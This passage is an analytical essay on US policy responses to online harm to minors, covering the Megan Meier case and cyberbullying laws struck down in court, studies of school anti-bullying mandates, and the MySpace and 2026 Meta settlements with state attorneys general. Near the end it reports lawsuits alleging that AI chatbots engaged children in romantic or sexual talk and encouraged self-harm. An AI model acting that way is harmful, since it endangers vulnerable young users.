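In September 2006, a MySpace user posing as a 16-year-old boy called Josh Evans began flirting with Megan Meier, who lived in a suburb of St. Louis. Megan had a history of depression, and her mother monitored the friendship, according to the Megan Meier Foundation's *Megan's Story*, an edited version of the first newspaper report. In mid-October "Josh" turned on her, other users joined in, and Megan took her own life. About six weeks later, a neighbour told Megan's parents that the family of a former friend of hers had invented the boy. The friend's mother told police that she had started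 the account to find out what Megan was saying about her daughter. The authorities brought no charges because they knew of none that applied. Megan's parents wanted state or federal law changed to make it a crime for an adult to do this to a child.

The St. Charles Journal, a local newspaper, published the story on November 13, 2007, and The Philadelphia Inquirer covered it four days later in *Girl kills herself after hoax Internet friendship ends* (2007). On November 21 the aldermen of Dardenne Prairie, the family's town, voted unanimously to make online harassment a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500 and up to 90 days in jail. The vote came 13 months after the death but only eight days after the Journal's story, so publicity probably prompted it. The Digital Media Law Project's *Missouri Town Makes Online Harassment a Crime After Megan Meier's Suicide* warned that the ordinance was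 likely to be unconstitutional because it seemed to cover protected speech, though this assessment relied on press accounts of the wording.

Missouri legislators then extended an existing harassment offence, which Justia's *2012 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2012) traces to 1977, to cover electronic messages. They also raised the penalties, so that anyone aged 21 or over who harassed someone aged 17 or under could go to prison for up to four years. Megan's mother, Tina Meier, testified to a legislative committee in 2008 and later attended the signing ceremony, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Missouri court strikes down part of 2008 harassment law*. The bill passed on May 16, the governor signed it in June, and it took effect on August 28.

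The Missouri Senate's press release *State Lawmakers Give Full Support to Cyber Stalking Law* (2008) names Megan's case as the inspiration for the law and quotes its sponsor promising to punish those responsible. It mentions no research on whether stiffer penalties deter harassment, which makes the response it describes close to what Hugh Heclo calls a conditioned reflex.

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. The day before the Missouri bill passed, they obtained an indictment of Lori Drew, the mother of Megan's former friend. MySpace's terms of service prohibited false information and harassment. Prosecutors argued that a person who broke those terms was using the company's computers without authorisation, and that doing so to inflict emotional distress was a felony. In November 2008 a jury acquitted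 Drew of the felonies and failed to agree on a conspiracy charge, but convicted her of three misdemeanours for unauthorised access alone.

The US District Court for the Central District of California set those convictions aside in *United States of America v. Lori Drew* (2009). Judge George Wu reasoned that if every deliberate breach of a website's terms were a crime, website owners would in effect write criminal law, and prosecutors could pick whichever offenders they liked. Lonely people who lied about their height would be criminals, as would a parent who used MySpace to sell a daughter's Girl Scout cookies. On the prosecution's theory, Megan had committed the same kind of offence as Drew, because she was 13 and MySpace's terms required members to be at least 14.

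The ordinance, the state law and the prosecution all blamed the harm on a malicious user. Dardenne Prairie's mayor said that "harassment is harassment regardless of the mechanism or tool." But the trial produced a good deal of evidence about how MySpace worked. A MySpace vice-president testified that the site had at one point been gaining an estimated 230,000 accounts a day and that, apart from some checks on photographs, it generally did not monitor whether new accounts complied with its terms. In 2006 people could join by ticking a box without opening the terms. Critics of social media later built lawsuits on facts like these. In 2008, however, prosecutors treated MySpace as the owner of the computers that Drew had misused, while state attorneys general addressed the site's safety features in a separate agreement.

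The diagnosis was reasonable, since an adult had deceived a child, but it left out how easily a stranger could pass as a teenage boy on a site that 13-year-olds were not supposed to use.

### What courts did to the criminal laws

Other states were passing laws at the same time. ABC News' *Prosecutors Bringing Charges Under Law Inspired by Megan Meier Suicide* (2008) counted at least 19 states that would have cyberbullying laws by January 2009, nine of which had passed them in 2008. Such laws are either criminal harassment statutes, which punish the sender, or school mandates, which require districts to adopt anti-bullying policies and leave discipline to schools. Every state eventually adopted a school mandate, while at least 18 had criminal penalties by 2016, according to Insurance Journal's *North Carolina Supreme Court Strikes Down Cyberbullying Law* (2016).

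The criminal statutes raised First Amendment problems. American courts call a law overbroad, and will not enforce it, if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it targets. In *State of Missouri v. Danny Vaughn* (2012), the Supreme Court of Missouri held that part of Missouri's law was overbroad. Vaughn had kept telephoning his former wife after she told him to stop, and prosecutors charged him under a clause against "repeated unwanted communication". The judges struck out that clause because it did not require the messages to harass anybody, so a Salvation Army bell-ringer who asked the same passer-by twice for a donation could have been guilty.

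The court upheld another clause, on acts intended to frighten or distress, by interpreting it to cover only substantial distress. Vaughn had not challenged the clauses on distressing a person aged 17 or under and on anonymous electronic messages, which best fitted Megan's case. The ruling therefore removed little of the law's protection for children like Megan.

In 2010, Albany County in New York made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to send an electronic communication with no legitimate purpose and with intent to harass, annoy or humiliate another person. A month after the law took effect, a 16-year-old boy set up an anonymous Facebook page with photographs of schoolmates and descriptions of their supposed sex lives. In *People v Marquan M* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals called his posts repulsive but struck down the whole law, which as written also covered a telephone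 call meant to annoy an adult. The county admitted that it had drafted the law too broadly and asked the judges to keep only the parts about sexual material and children. The majority refused because that would have meant writing a new statute. A dissenting judge thought a few deletions would have been enough.

North Carolina's 2009 statute made it a crime to post information online with intent to intimidate or torment a minor. The test case, *State v. Bishop*, concerned Facebook insults between high school students. A lower court upheld the law, reasoning that tormenting someone is conduct, not speech. In 2016 the state's supreme court unanimously disagreed. It held that the law punished some messages and not others, so the state had to show that no narrower rule would protect children as well. The state could not show this, because the law did not define "torment" and applied even if the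 victim never saw the post. The UNC School of Government's *Cyberbullying Statute Struck Down* notes that other parts of the statute remained in force, including a ban on building a fake profile to torment a minor. That ban closely matches what happened to Megan, and it may be easier to defend because it concerns a kind of fraud.

Nova Scotia's experience was similar under a different constitution. Its legislature passed the Cyber-safety Act only three weeks after the death of Rehtaeh Parsons in 2013, according to York University's *Crouch v Snell* (2015). Victims could obtain a protection order without notice to the accused, who risked imprisonment for breaking it. In December 2015, the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia ruled in *Crouch v. Snell* (2015), a dispute between two former business partners, that the Act violated the rights to free expression and liberty. The judge found that it restricted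 expression more than necessary, calling it "a colossal failure" in that respect. As the lawyer Jennifer Taylor explains in *Striking down the Nova Scotia Cyber-safety Act*, the Act required no proof of intent or harm, and its definition of cyberbullying was so wide that it could have covered a text telling neighbours their house was on fire.

Besides news coverage, legislators in Nova Scotia had a provincial task force's 2012 report on cyberbullying, completed before Parsons died. Taylor describes the report as a catalyst for the Act. By Birkland's standard, this was better than making policy without an inquiry. Even so, the statute was badly drafted, and three weeks gave legislators very little time to find its faults.

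Two of these four cases involved teenagers insulting other teenagers, and two involved adults in private quarrels. None resembled the Meier case, in which a woman deceived a child. Appeals are not a representative sample, because defendants with strong free speech arguments have the most reason to bring them. ABC News reported that the first people charged in Missouri included a 21-year-old woman accused of sending taunting texts to a 17-year-old girl, which is closer to what legislators had in mind. Still, a broad harassment law gives prosecutors power over many disputes that its sponsors never considered.

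Missouri's legislature responded to its defeat in court by rewriting the statute. By 2016 the law covered acts done "without good cause" and with the purpose of causing emotional distress, which it defined as markedly worse than everyday unhappiness. Much of this wording follows the clause that had survived in 2012, so the drafters had evidently read that judgment. They also made conviction easier in one respect, because the victim no longer has to suffer any distress. The same court upheld the new version in *State of Missouri v. Joshua Steven Collins* (2022), which concerned a man who had sent his probation officer menacing Facebook messages about her children.

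Albany County introduced a replacement law within months of losing to the NYCLU, the civil liberties group that had challenged the original. The NYCLU said the county had acted hastily and with little notice, and urged it to carry out New York's school-based law instead.

### Measuring the school mandates

The school mandates began before the Meier case, so Megan's death can explain only part of their spread. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality* (Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia, 2024) dates the first mandate to 2001, in Louisiana, and the last to 2015, in Montana. The stricter mandates require schools to keep written records of each report, apply graduated penalties and train staff, while others offer little more than recommendations.

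Because states acted in different years, economists could estimate the laws' effects using difference-in-differences. In a made-up example, the share of students who are bullied falls from 22% to 18% in a state that adopts a law, and from 21% to 19% over the same years in a state that doesn't. Economists treat the second state's two-point fall as what would have happened in the first state without the law. They subtract it from the first state's four-point fall and estimate that the law reduced bullying by two points.

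The subtraction works only if the two states would have followed parallel paths without the law. Researchers can use an event study to check whether the states were already diverging before the law. They can also look for an "effect" on people whom the law does not cover. Finding one would suggest that something other than the law was influencing the results.

Sabia and Bass (2015), in *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Reduce Youth Violence?*, made the first comprehensive estimate of the laws' effects. They used surveys of high school students from 1993 to 2013, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and state agencies, along with arrest records and a list of school shootings. Strict, comprehensive mandates were associated with 7 to 13% less violence in schools and 8 to 12% less bullying. Slightly older young adults, whom the laws did not cover, showed no comparable change, which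 supports the view that the laws caused the declines. Sabia and Bass also linked the laws to fewer deaths in school shootings by teenagers, but this result is less certain because they identified only 135 shootings in 20 years.

The surveys did not ask about bullying at school until 2009, when 31 states had already adopted a mandate or were about to. For much of the country, there was therefore no baseline for the main thing the laws were supposed to change. Sabia and Bass could track fights, threats and fear of going to school over a longer period.

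In *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors Among Teenagers*, Rees, Sabia and Kumpas (2022) found that the laws were associated with a 13 to 16% fall in the suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18. They also found less bullying, depression and suicidal thinking, with the largest effects among girls and among students who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning. Their event studies and tests on unaffected groups support a causal interpretation.

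The fall in suicides is a little hard to explain by the drop in bullying alone. Across all students, bullying fell by roughly a tenth. If it had fallen evenly among victims, suicides could have fallen by at most a tenth, even if bullying had caused all of them. The larger fall could be because the laws helped girls more than boys or prevented the most severe cases. Staff watching for bullying may also notice students in distress for other reasons. These explanations are all plausible, but the exact percentage remains uncertain.

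Churchill and colleagues then examined which teenagers benefited. Their student surveys covered 1991 to 2017, so they could observe 23 states both before and after adoption. The previous team could not do this for those states because its survey data began in 2009. Among overweight and obese teenagers, the laws were associated with a 6% fall in seriously considering suicide (1.1 percentage points) and a 19% fall in attempts that needed medical treatment (0.6 percentage points). They detected no significant change among teenagers of healthy weight.

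The study also found a 12% fall in cyberbullying of overweight and obese girls, according to UMass Amherst, where one of the researchers was a doctoral student. Legislators had reason to fear that stricter schools would push bullying onto phones, but for this group at least, the laws seem to have helped online as well as at school.

Other studies show that these benefits are limited. Muratori and Sabia (2020), in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Youth Risky Health Behaviors*, confirmed that bullying fell by about two percentage points. But they found little evidence that the average teenager drank, smoked, used marijuana or had risky sex less often, or that obesity declined. Binge drinking did fall among lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students. These findings give little support to the claim by some campaigners that bullying is the root of many other teenage troubles.

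Hatzenbuehler, Flores and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-bullying Policies and Disparities in Bullying*, examined 79,577 students in 28 states and found no sign that stronger laws narrowed the gap in bullying between heavier students and others. They asked a different question from the study of overweight teenagers, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. All 28 states already had a law and the data came from a single year, so the researchers could compare kinds of law but could not measure what changed when a state adopted its first. They also measured bullying rather than suicidal behaviour.

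Together, the five evaluations make it likely that the stricter school mandates reduced bullying and helped some of the students most exposed to it. However, the evaluations are not independent of each other. Joseph Sabia is an author of four of them, and all five use the same family of student surveys, so a flaw in those surveys would affect all five. Churchill and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in the Netherlands, in which bullying and depression fell in 15 schools that ran an anti-bullying programme compared with 32 that did not. The difference disappeared after the programme ended.

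### Evidence that came after the votes

Sabia and Bass released their results in July 2015, three months after Montana's law took effect. If Montana's law is counted as the last, every state had decided whether to adopt a mandate before anyone had properly measured what mandates did. Muratori and Sabia use a different definition and put the last adoption in 2019, in which case a few states could have read the research before adopting theirs. The suicide findings appeared in a journal in 2022, 21 years after Louisiana's law. Orben and Matias describe this delay, although here the evidence eventually supported the policy.

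States could still have used the research to improve their laws. UMass Amherst reports that comprehensive laws, particularly those with penalties and records of repeat offenders, appear to work best. Overweight teenagers seem to have gained most from the laws, yet only three states name body weight or physical appearance as something that puts a student at risk. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the study of overweight teenagers dates from December 2024, and Hatzenbuehler and colleagues found that naming weight in a law made no measurable difference to the gap in bullying.

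There is also no clear sign that the school evaluations shaped what officials did next. Officials responded to teen social media mainly with lawsuits and age limits, and neither depends on knowing whether school mandates work. They had some reason to look beyond schools, since a school has no bully to discipline when a teenager is alone with a video feed or a chatbot. Training staff to spot students in distress, and to keep a record when they do, would apply to these cases more easily than discipline.

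On the indicators of learning, the episode scores best for redrafting after defeats in court.

| Indicator | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis changed | No | Criminal laws blamed the user throughout. School mandates gave duties to an institution, but the first of them came five years before Megan's death |
| Legislators dropped failed tools | No | Albany County answered the loss of one criminal law by introducing another |
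| Drafting answered court losses | Yes, in Missouri | The rewritten statute borrowed wording that had survived and passed its next test |
| Legislators built in evidence gathering | Partly | Some mandates require schools to report incidents to the state. Missouri kept no statewide statistics on cyberbullying prosecutions when its law began |
| Results led to amendment or repeal | No clear case | The main evaluations came after nearly all the laws, and no state is known to have changed its mandate because of them |
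| Rules reached the next technology | Partly | In 2012 New York extended its school law to "any form of electronic communication", which covers bullying on a new app but not harm from a chatbot's own replies |
| Officials measured outcomes | Partly | Government surveys supplied the data, but university economists did the evaluations, and the question on school bullying came too late for most states |

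## State attorneys general: the 2008 MySpace agreement and the 2026 Meta settlement

In January 2008, two months after the St. Charles Journal published Megan Meier's story, attorneys general from 49 states announced an agreement with MySpace, the site where the hoax took place. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, usually elected, who can sue companies that deceive or mistreat consumers. In August 2026, nearly the same group of offices settled with Meta over the design of Instagram and Facebook. Most of the attorneys general had changed by then, so comparing the two cases shows what the offices retained.

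### Forty-nine states and MySpace

The negotiations with MySpace began before Megan died, so her case did not prompt them. Florida's announcement, reproduced in LawFuel's *MySpace Deal Struck By Florida Attorney General For Greater Social Networking Safety*, describes nearly two years of talks. The attorneys general mainly feared adults who used the site to find children, although AP's *MySpace adds measures against predators* (2008) also mentions cyberbullies.

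MySpace promised to make it harder for adults to contact children, improve the software that spotted underage users, and create a closed "high school" section for under-18s. It would also respond to content complaints within 72 hours and hire a contractor to find inappropriate images. Parents could submit a child's email address, and MySpace would bar anyone using it from creating a profile, according to the State of Maine's announcement. A child could get around that by opening another email account. MySpace accepted independent monitoring, but it paid no penalty and no court supervised the agreement.

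MySpace and the attorneys general wanted other sites to follow. Their joint statement, which Forno (2008) forwarded to a mailing list in *Myspace Safety & Security Statement*, was "designed for industry-wide adoption". Facebook accepted nearly identical principles in May 2008. The Arizona Attorney General's *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Sites Safety*, which is Facebook's version, calls for "robust and effective" safety tools, including technology to authenticate identity. Meta, then called Facebook, had made promises about child safety to most of the same offices 18 years before its 2026 settlement.

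The agreement also created the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, a group of internet companies, child protection organisations and experts on identity checks. The attorneys general wanted it to find a way to verify users' ages. The Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces MySpace to Adopt Multiple Safety Measures* (2008) describes the task force's job as developing age verification technology, while the Georgia Attorney General (2008) more cautiously promised "a review of identity authentication tools". The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, reported that the group would update the attorneys general every three months.

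The group's final report, the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), found that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the threats minors faced most often, online and offline. Adults who sought sex with minors were a real but less common danger, and the typical victim was a teenager who knew she was dealing with an adult. Age verification was appealing in principle but had serious weaknesses. For example, a site can check an adult's details against public records, but few such records include children. The attorneys general had wanted a tool, but the group declined to recommend any single technology and warned against relying on technology alone.

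Several attorneys general objected to the report. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had led the negotiations alongside Roy Cooper of North Carolina, complained that it played down the threat from predators. The objection had some basis, because prosecutors see terrible cases that surveys of ordinary teenagers can miss. But the attorneys general had asked a technical question, and they kept pressing for age verification after getting an answer they didn't like. In Birkland's terms, this was a serious inquiry with little effect on policy. They also had no obvious use for the finding about peers, because a consumer protection office can negotiate with a website much more easily than it can change how teenagers treat each other.

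### From Instagram's internal research to a courtroom

The documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 gave attorneys general a different kind of case. In a 2019 internal presentation, Facebook researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure described girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that many teenagers said Instagram helped with other problems. The research was scientifically limited because a survey that asks people what made them feel worse cannot establish the cause.

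Under consumer protection law, however, a state can sue a company for deception if the company tells parents that its product is safe while its own staff report problems. The state does not first have to settle whether social media causes depression across the population. The disclosures therefore let attorneys general act while the scientific dispute that Orben and Matias describe continued.

A nationwide investigation of Meta began in 2021, according to CyberInsider. On October 24, 2023, 33 states sued Meta jointly in federal court in California, and other states sued in their own courts. The federal complaint alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to keep young people using them and had misled the public about the risks. It also alleged that Meta had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get parental consent before collecting data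 from children under 13. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) quotes Meta's reply that it already had more than 30 tools to support teenagers and families, and that it would have preferred to work on standards for the whole industry.

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, where the state had sued separately, jurors found that Meta had broken consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. A judge later ordered design changes. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled her claims before the trial. The verdicts showed Meta that jurors would accept arguments about design, though they did not settle the scientific dispute.

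In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' federal claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She found genuine disputes over deception, harmful design and how much Meta knew about users under 13. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on August 18. The first witness, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar, testified that the company had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13. He said Meta was very good at detecting fake accounts but had set no goals for checking the ages of suspected children.

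*Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (Cobb, 2026) cites an estimate that the case could have cost Meta up to $1.4 trillion. Meta was never likely to pay that much, but the potential liability made a verdict risky. The company settled on August 26, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. Talks had already lasted more than two years, according to the joint motion published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge questioned lawyers about the details and approved the agreement the same day.

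### What Meta agreed to change

The main restriction is on time. By default, users under 18 will get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that examined the court documents, describes several exceptions. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours, so a teenager who has used up that time can still message friends or watch a longer video.

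The time limit is drafted much more carefully than MySpace's email blocklist and addresses some obvious workarounds. Meta must add up the time a teenager spends on different accounts, including accounts it can link only by clues such as a shared phone number or device. When time runs out, Meta may not suggest that the teenager switch to another of its apps or open their messages.

Meta must also hide the number of likes by default and stop teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. But the settlement leaves it to teenagers or their parents to turn off autoplay or to replace the personalised feed with posts from accounts the teenagers follow. Few people change default settings, as Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson (2026) in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. She called the treatment of the feed a "major missed opportunity", because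 the states had sued over features built for compulsive use. She also doubted that a feed in date order was the best alternative, because users tend to dislike it. She would have let users choose the topics and people they see.

All these rules depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, so the settlement limits how often it may mistake a user aged 13 to 17 for an adult. The maximum error rates depend on whether Meta licenses a commercially available method for determining age or builds its own.

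| User's real age | Commercial method, within one year | Meta's own method, within one year | Meta's own method, within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 13–15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |

A commercial method, for example, could let up to 100 of every 1,000 users aged 16 or 17 pass as adults and escape the restrictions, and up to 30 of every 1,000 aged 13 to 15. An accredited outside tester must check each method every year. The states' decision to specify how well age verification must work is a real advance on 2008, when they asked a task force whether it could work.

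However, the targets cover only one type of error. A system could meet them by treating many adults as teenagers, and those adults would then have to prove their age. Meta will treat users as teenagers, whatever birthday they gave, if it has not assessed their age within 14 days of their joining. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jackson that the age checks would force Meta to collect more data on all its users. Fortune (2026) quotes the group warning about "invasive age assurance".

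Checks for younger children raise a further privacy problem, because Meta needs data from children under 13 to build a model that recognises them, and COPPA restricts that data. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* points out that the states gave up their own child privacy claims over this data, and that Meta's duty to build the model depends on that concession. The settlement bars Meta from using the data for advertising.

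### Why reports gave both 17 and 18 billion dollars

Part of the settlement money is uncertain, and press reports disagreed about the total, mostly because of Texas. JURIST puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas, which was not part of the joint lawsuit, reached its own settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) announced "approximately $18 billion" and included Texas in its list of 52 attorneys general. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also reaches about $18 billion by combining the two agreements.

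The main agreement breaks down as follows, using PPC Land's figures from the court exhibits.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed, in ten instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Contingent on Meta's rivals, in ten instalments | $5.02 billion |
| Separate claims over Facebook data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

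The states announced $17.1 billion, which excludes legal costs. About $12.1 billion of that is guaranteed. Meta rounded the components of its total, so it differs from the sum of the exhibits and the Texas settlement by up to a few hundred million dollars.

Jackson notes that the settlement will cost Meta about three months' profit. The payments are spread over a decade, and each guaranteed instalment is about $1.17 billion, less than two days of the company's advertising revenue at the rate it reported for the second quarter of 2026. MySpace paid nothing under its 2008 agreement. The Meta settlement allows but does not require the states to spend the money on crisis lines, youth programmes, phone-free schools and other listed purposes.

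The contingent $5.02 billion has attracted the sharpest criticism. States receive it only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under substantially equivalent limits and age checks, and if the most profitable of them also agree to make comparable payments. Meta's announcement mentions only YouTube and TikTok, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) confirms that the conditions also apply to Snap. California, for example, is guaranteed about $1.54 billion from the main instalments and could receive another $660 million if the conditions are met.

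In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, the internet law scholar Daphne Keller (2026) says she could find no precedent for a company paying officials a "bounty" to impose particular rules on its competitors. She adds that TikTok then adopted the idea. Meta justifies the bounty by arguing that teenagers who run out of time on one app will move to another. This is plausible, and an agreement with one company can do little about it. But an attorney general deciding whether to sue YouTube now has a financial reason to seek Meta's terms, even if different terms would suit YouTube better.

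The same condition determines how strict the rules become. If the rivals join, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app, with a combined maximum of two hours, and the night block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Otherwise, the time limits last only five years. Evidence about whether teenagers sleep better would not trigger the stricter limits.

### An auditor with access but limited power

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will review Meta's compliance annually for five years. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, question staff, and report concerns directly to the states. According to Bansal and Hendrix, Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states can still go to court if Meta breaks the agreement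 itself.

Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a group of technology safety specialists, welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements. But he said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents would probably never see the data. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries. Summaries can show whether Meta passed, but outside researchers need the underlying numbers to judge whether the limits helped.

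This is still a great improvement on 2008, when the states relied mainly on MySpace's cooperation. Facebook has had outside privacy audits under a federal order since 2012, but the age-check targets give this auditor something specific to test. Béjar praised that section in ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), saying Meta should be judged "on effectiveness, not effort." Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, which will limit what researchers can conclude.

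Most of the numerical requirements measure whether Meta carries out the safeguards. For instance, Meta must give the auditor figures on how well break reminders work for heavy users and set a target for removing accounts held by children under 13. None of these figures shows whether teenagers are better off. Many of the product changes are due by late February 2027, so researchers had about six months after the settlement to collect a baseline.

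### What critics and defenders disagree about

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the settlement in a statement, saying it would make social media "less dangerous for our kids". OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) quotes the state's promise of "real transparency". Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, welcomed hidden likes and quieter notifications, protections it said young people had requested for years. Common Sense Media's Holly Grosshans approved of much of the deal but wished the trial had continued so the public could hear more about what Meta knew.

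Béjar compared the two-hour daily limit to letting a child drink alcohol for two hours a day. He objected that Meta still decides what counts as harmful and what its recommendation system shows during that time. Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that infinite scroll remains, and Fairplay, a child advocacy group, wanted recommendation algorithms turned off by default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which litigates against technology companies, thought the agreement relied too much on parents to police their children. EPIC, a privacy group, called the commitments an improvement but wanted more.

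New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the settlement was weaker than what his state had obtained. New Mexico had taken its case to a verdict, so comparing the two outcomes helps test the claim that the other states settled too early. The comparison is imperfect because a company can get an order it opposes overturned on appeal, whereas Meta has accepted the settlement.

The other main dispute is about free speech. Courts have given mixed rulings on state laws that impose similar limits, and some critics told Jackson that the attorneys general had obtained by agreement what the Constitution might not have let them impose. Ruane doubts that teenagers who lose access to lawful speech could challenge the agreement. Settling is a more skilful way to avoid the First Amendment than rewriting a criminal harassment law after a court strikes it down. Whether it is a better way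 depends on the settlement's terms, which a legislature would have had to defend at a hearing.

Calvert (2026) reminds critics in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side gets everything in a settlement. The Meta settlement does not release private claims, and thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to News From The States.

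### TikTok's agreement with Alabama

A month after Meta settled, TikTok reached its first settlement with a state over teen safety. Alabama sued TikTok in 2025, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. The state will receive $116.2 million initially and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. The threshold is 40 others within a set period, according to *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (Novak Jones, 2026). Keller found that TikTok's product commitments resemble Meta's, sometimes word for word.

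The negotiators evidently used the Meta settlement, but they could not know whether its terms work, because Meta had not had to introduce most of them. Alabama now profits if other states accept TikTok's offer, which would increase the number of agreements without adding any evidence about children. The TikTok deal came shortly after a separate $400 million federal privacy settlement (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy*). Texas planned to take TikTok to trial in the autumn of 2026, according to Amestoy, a local journalist.

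### Eighteen years apart

| | MySpace, 2008 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Predators and inappropriate content | Compulsive use, deception and children's data |
| Payment | None | About $12.1 billion guaranteed, up to $17.1 billion, plus Texas |
| Enforcement | Voluntary commitments | Court judgment |
| Age checks | Better software and a task force | Maximum error rates and annual outside tests |
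| Parents' role | Submit a child's email address for blocking | Approve looser limits and control some settings |
| Outside oversight | Independent monitoring | Auditor with access to raw data |
| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |
| Spread to rivals | Invitation to join | $5 billion dependent on rivals |

Most importantly, the main concern changed. In 2008, the attorneys general asked MySpace to keep dangerous people and images away from children. In 2026, they restricted product features that could harm a child even if every other user behaved well. In Hall's terms, they changed the goal as well as the tools. Meta's internal research was a major reason for the change, so it meets the definition of learning from evidence. But the evidence came from an employee who disclosed it, and the states' own 2008 review of social networking had suggested that peers were the source of harm instead.

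The return of age checks and parental controls is more ambiguous. It may be habit, since attorneys general wanted both before they knew whether either worked. But trying age checks again could also be sensible, because software can now estimate age from a face, which was not practical for social networks in 2008. Australia's national minimum age will help test these checks at scale. The return of parental controls is harder to justify, since they help least where parents are absent, busy or unfamiliar with the app.

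### The same legal theory, applied to chatbots

The offices that pursued Meta soon turned their attention to AI companies. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies. They said social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had acted too slowly, and added, "Lesson learned." This is unusually direct evidence that officials were comparing the episodes. But the lesson they named was to act faster, and they did not mention the 2008 task force or which safeguards had worked.

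Utah had already combined claims about social media and AI chatbots in a June 2025 lawsuit against Snap. It alleged that Snapchat's features kept children on the app and that My AI, its built-in chatbot, gave minors dangerous advice. In January 2026 Kentucky, one of the four states that would take Meta to trial that August, sued Character.AI, alleging that the company had presented its chatbots as safe while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. Like the Meta case, both suits relied on consumer protection law, with claims about design, misleading assurances and children's data.

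This theory applies to chatbots at least as well as to social media. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, which is why the states suing Meta concentrated on its design and its own statements. A chatbot's replies come from the company's system, so the company has a weaker argument that somebody else wrote them. Attorneys general can also bring such a case under existing laws, without waiting for a legislature to define a companion chatbot. They still have to prove what a company promised and what its product did.

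The remedies have not carried over as easily. The Meta settlement provides for new social media platforms and defines when one counts as a rival, but it excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot. The exclusion is reasonable for a rule about video feeds, but it means that 52 attorneys general completed their largest agreement on child safety without using the clause on rivals to cover AI chatbots, which they were already suing over.

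| Indicator | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis changed | Yes | The states moved from dangerous users and images to harmful design, largely because of internal company research |
| Legislators dropped failed tools (here, attorneys general) | No | Age checks and parental controls returned, though age checks now have accuracy targets |
| Drafting answered court losses | Partly | A negotiated judgment avoids free speech challenges that have blocked some statutes, but does not resolve them |
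| Legislators built in evidence gathering (here, attorneys general) | Yes | The 2008 agreement created a task force, and the 2026 settlement provides for an auditor, outside tests and a research foundation |
| Results led to amendment or repeal | No | Stricter limits on Meta depend on its rivals, and many of the original limits have yet to start |
| Rules reached the next technology | Partly | The legal theory reached chatbots, but the settlement's provision for new platforms excludes them |
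| Officials measured outcomes | Not yet | The numerical targets cover only age checks and account removals |

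## The US Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has policed children's privacy online since before MySpace existed. It has applied the same privacy law, power to demand information and kind of audit to successive technologies, so its record shows whether an agency gets better at using its tools. But only Congress can change the laws the FTC enforces, and it has passed very little legislation about children on social media or chatbots.

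### A children's privacy law from 1998

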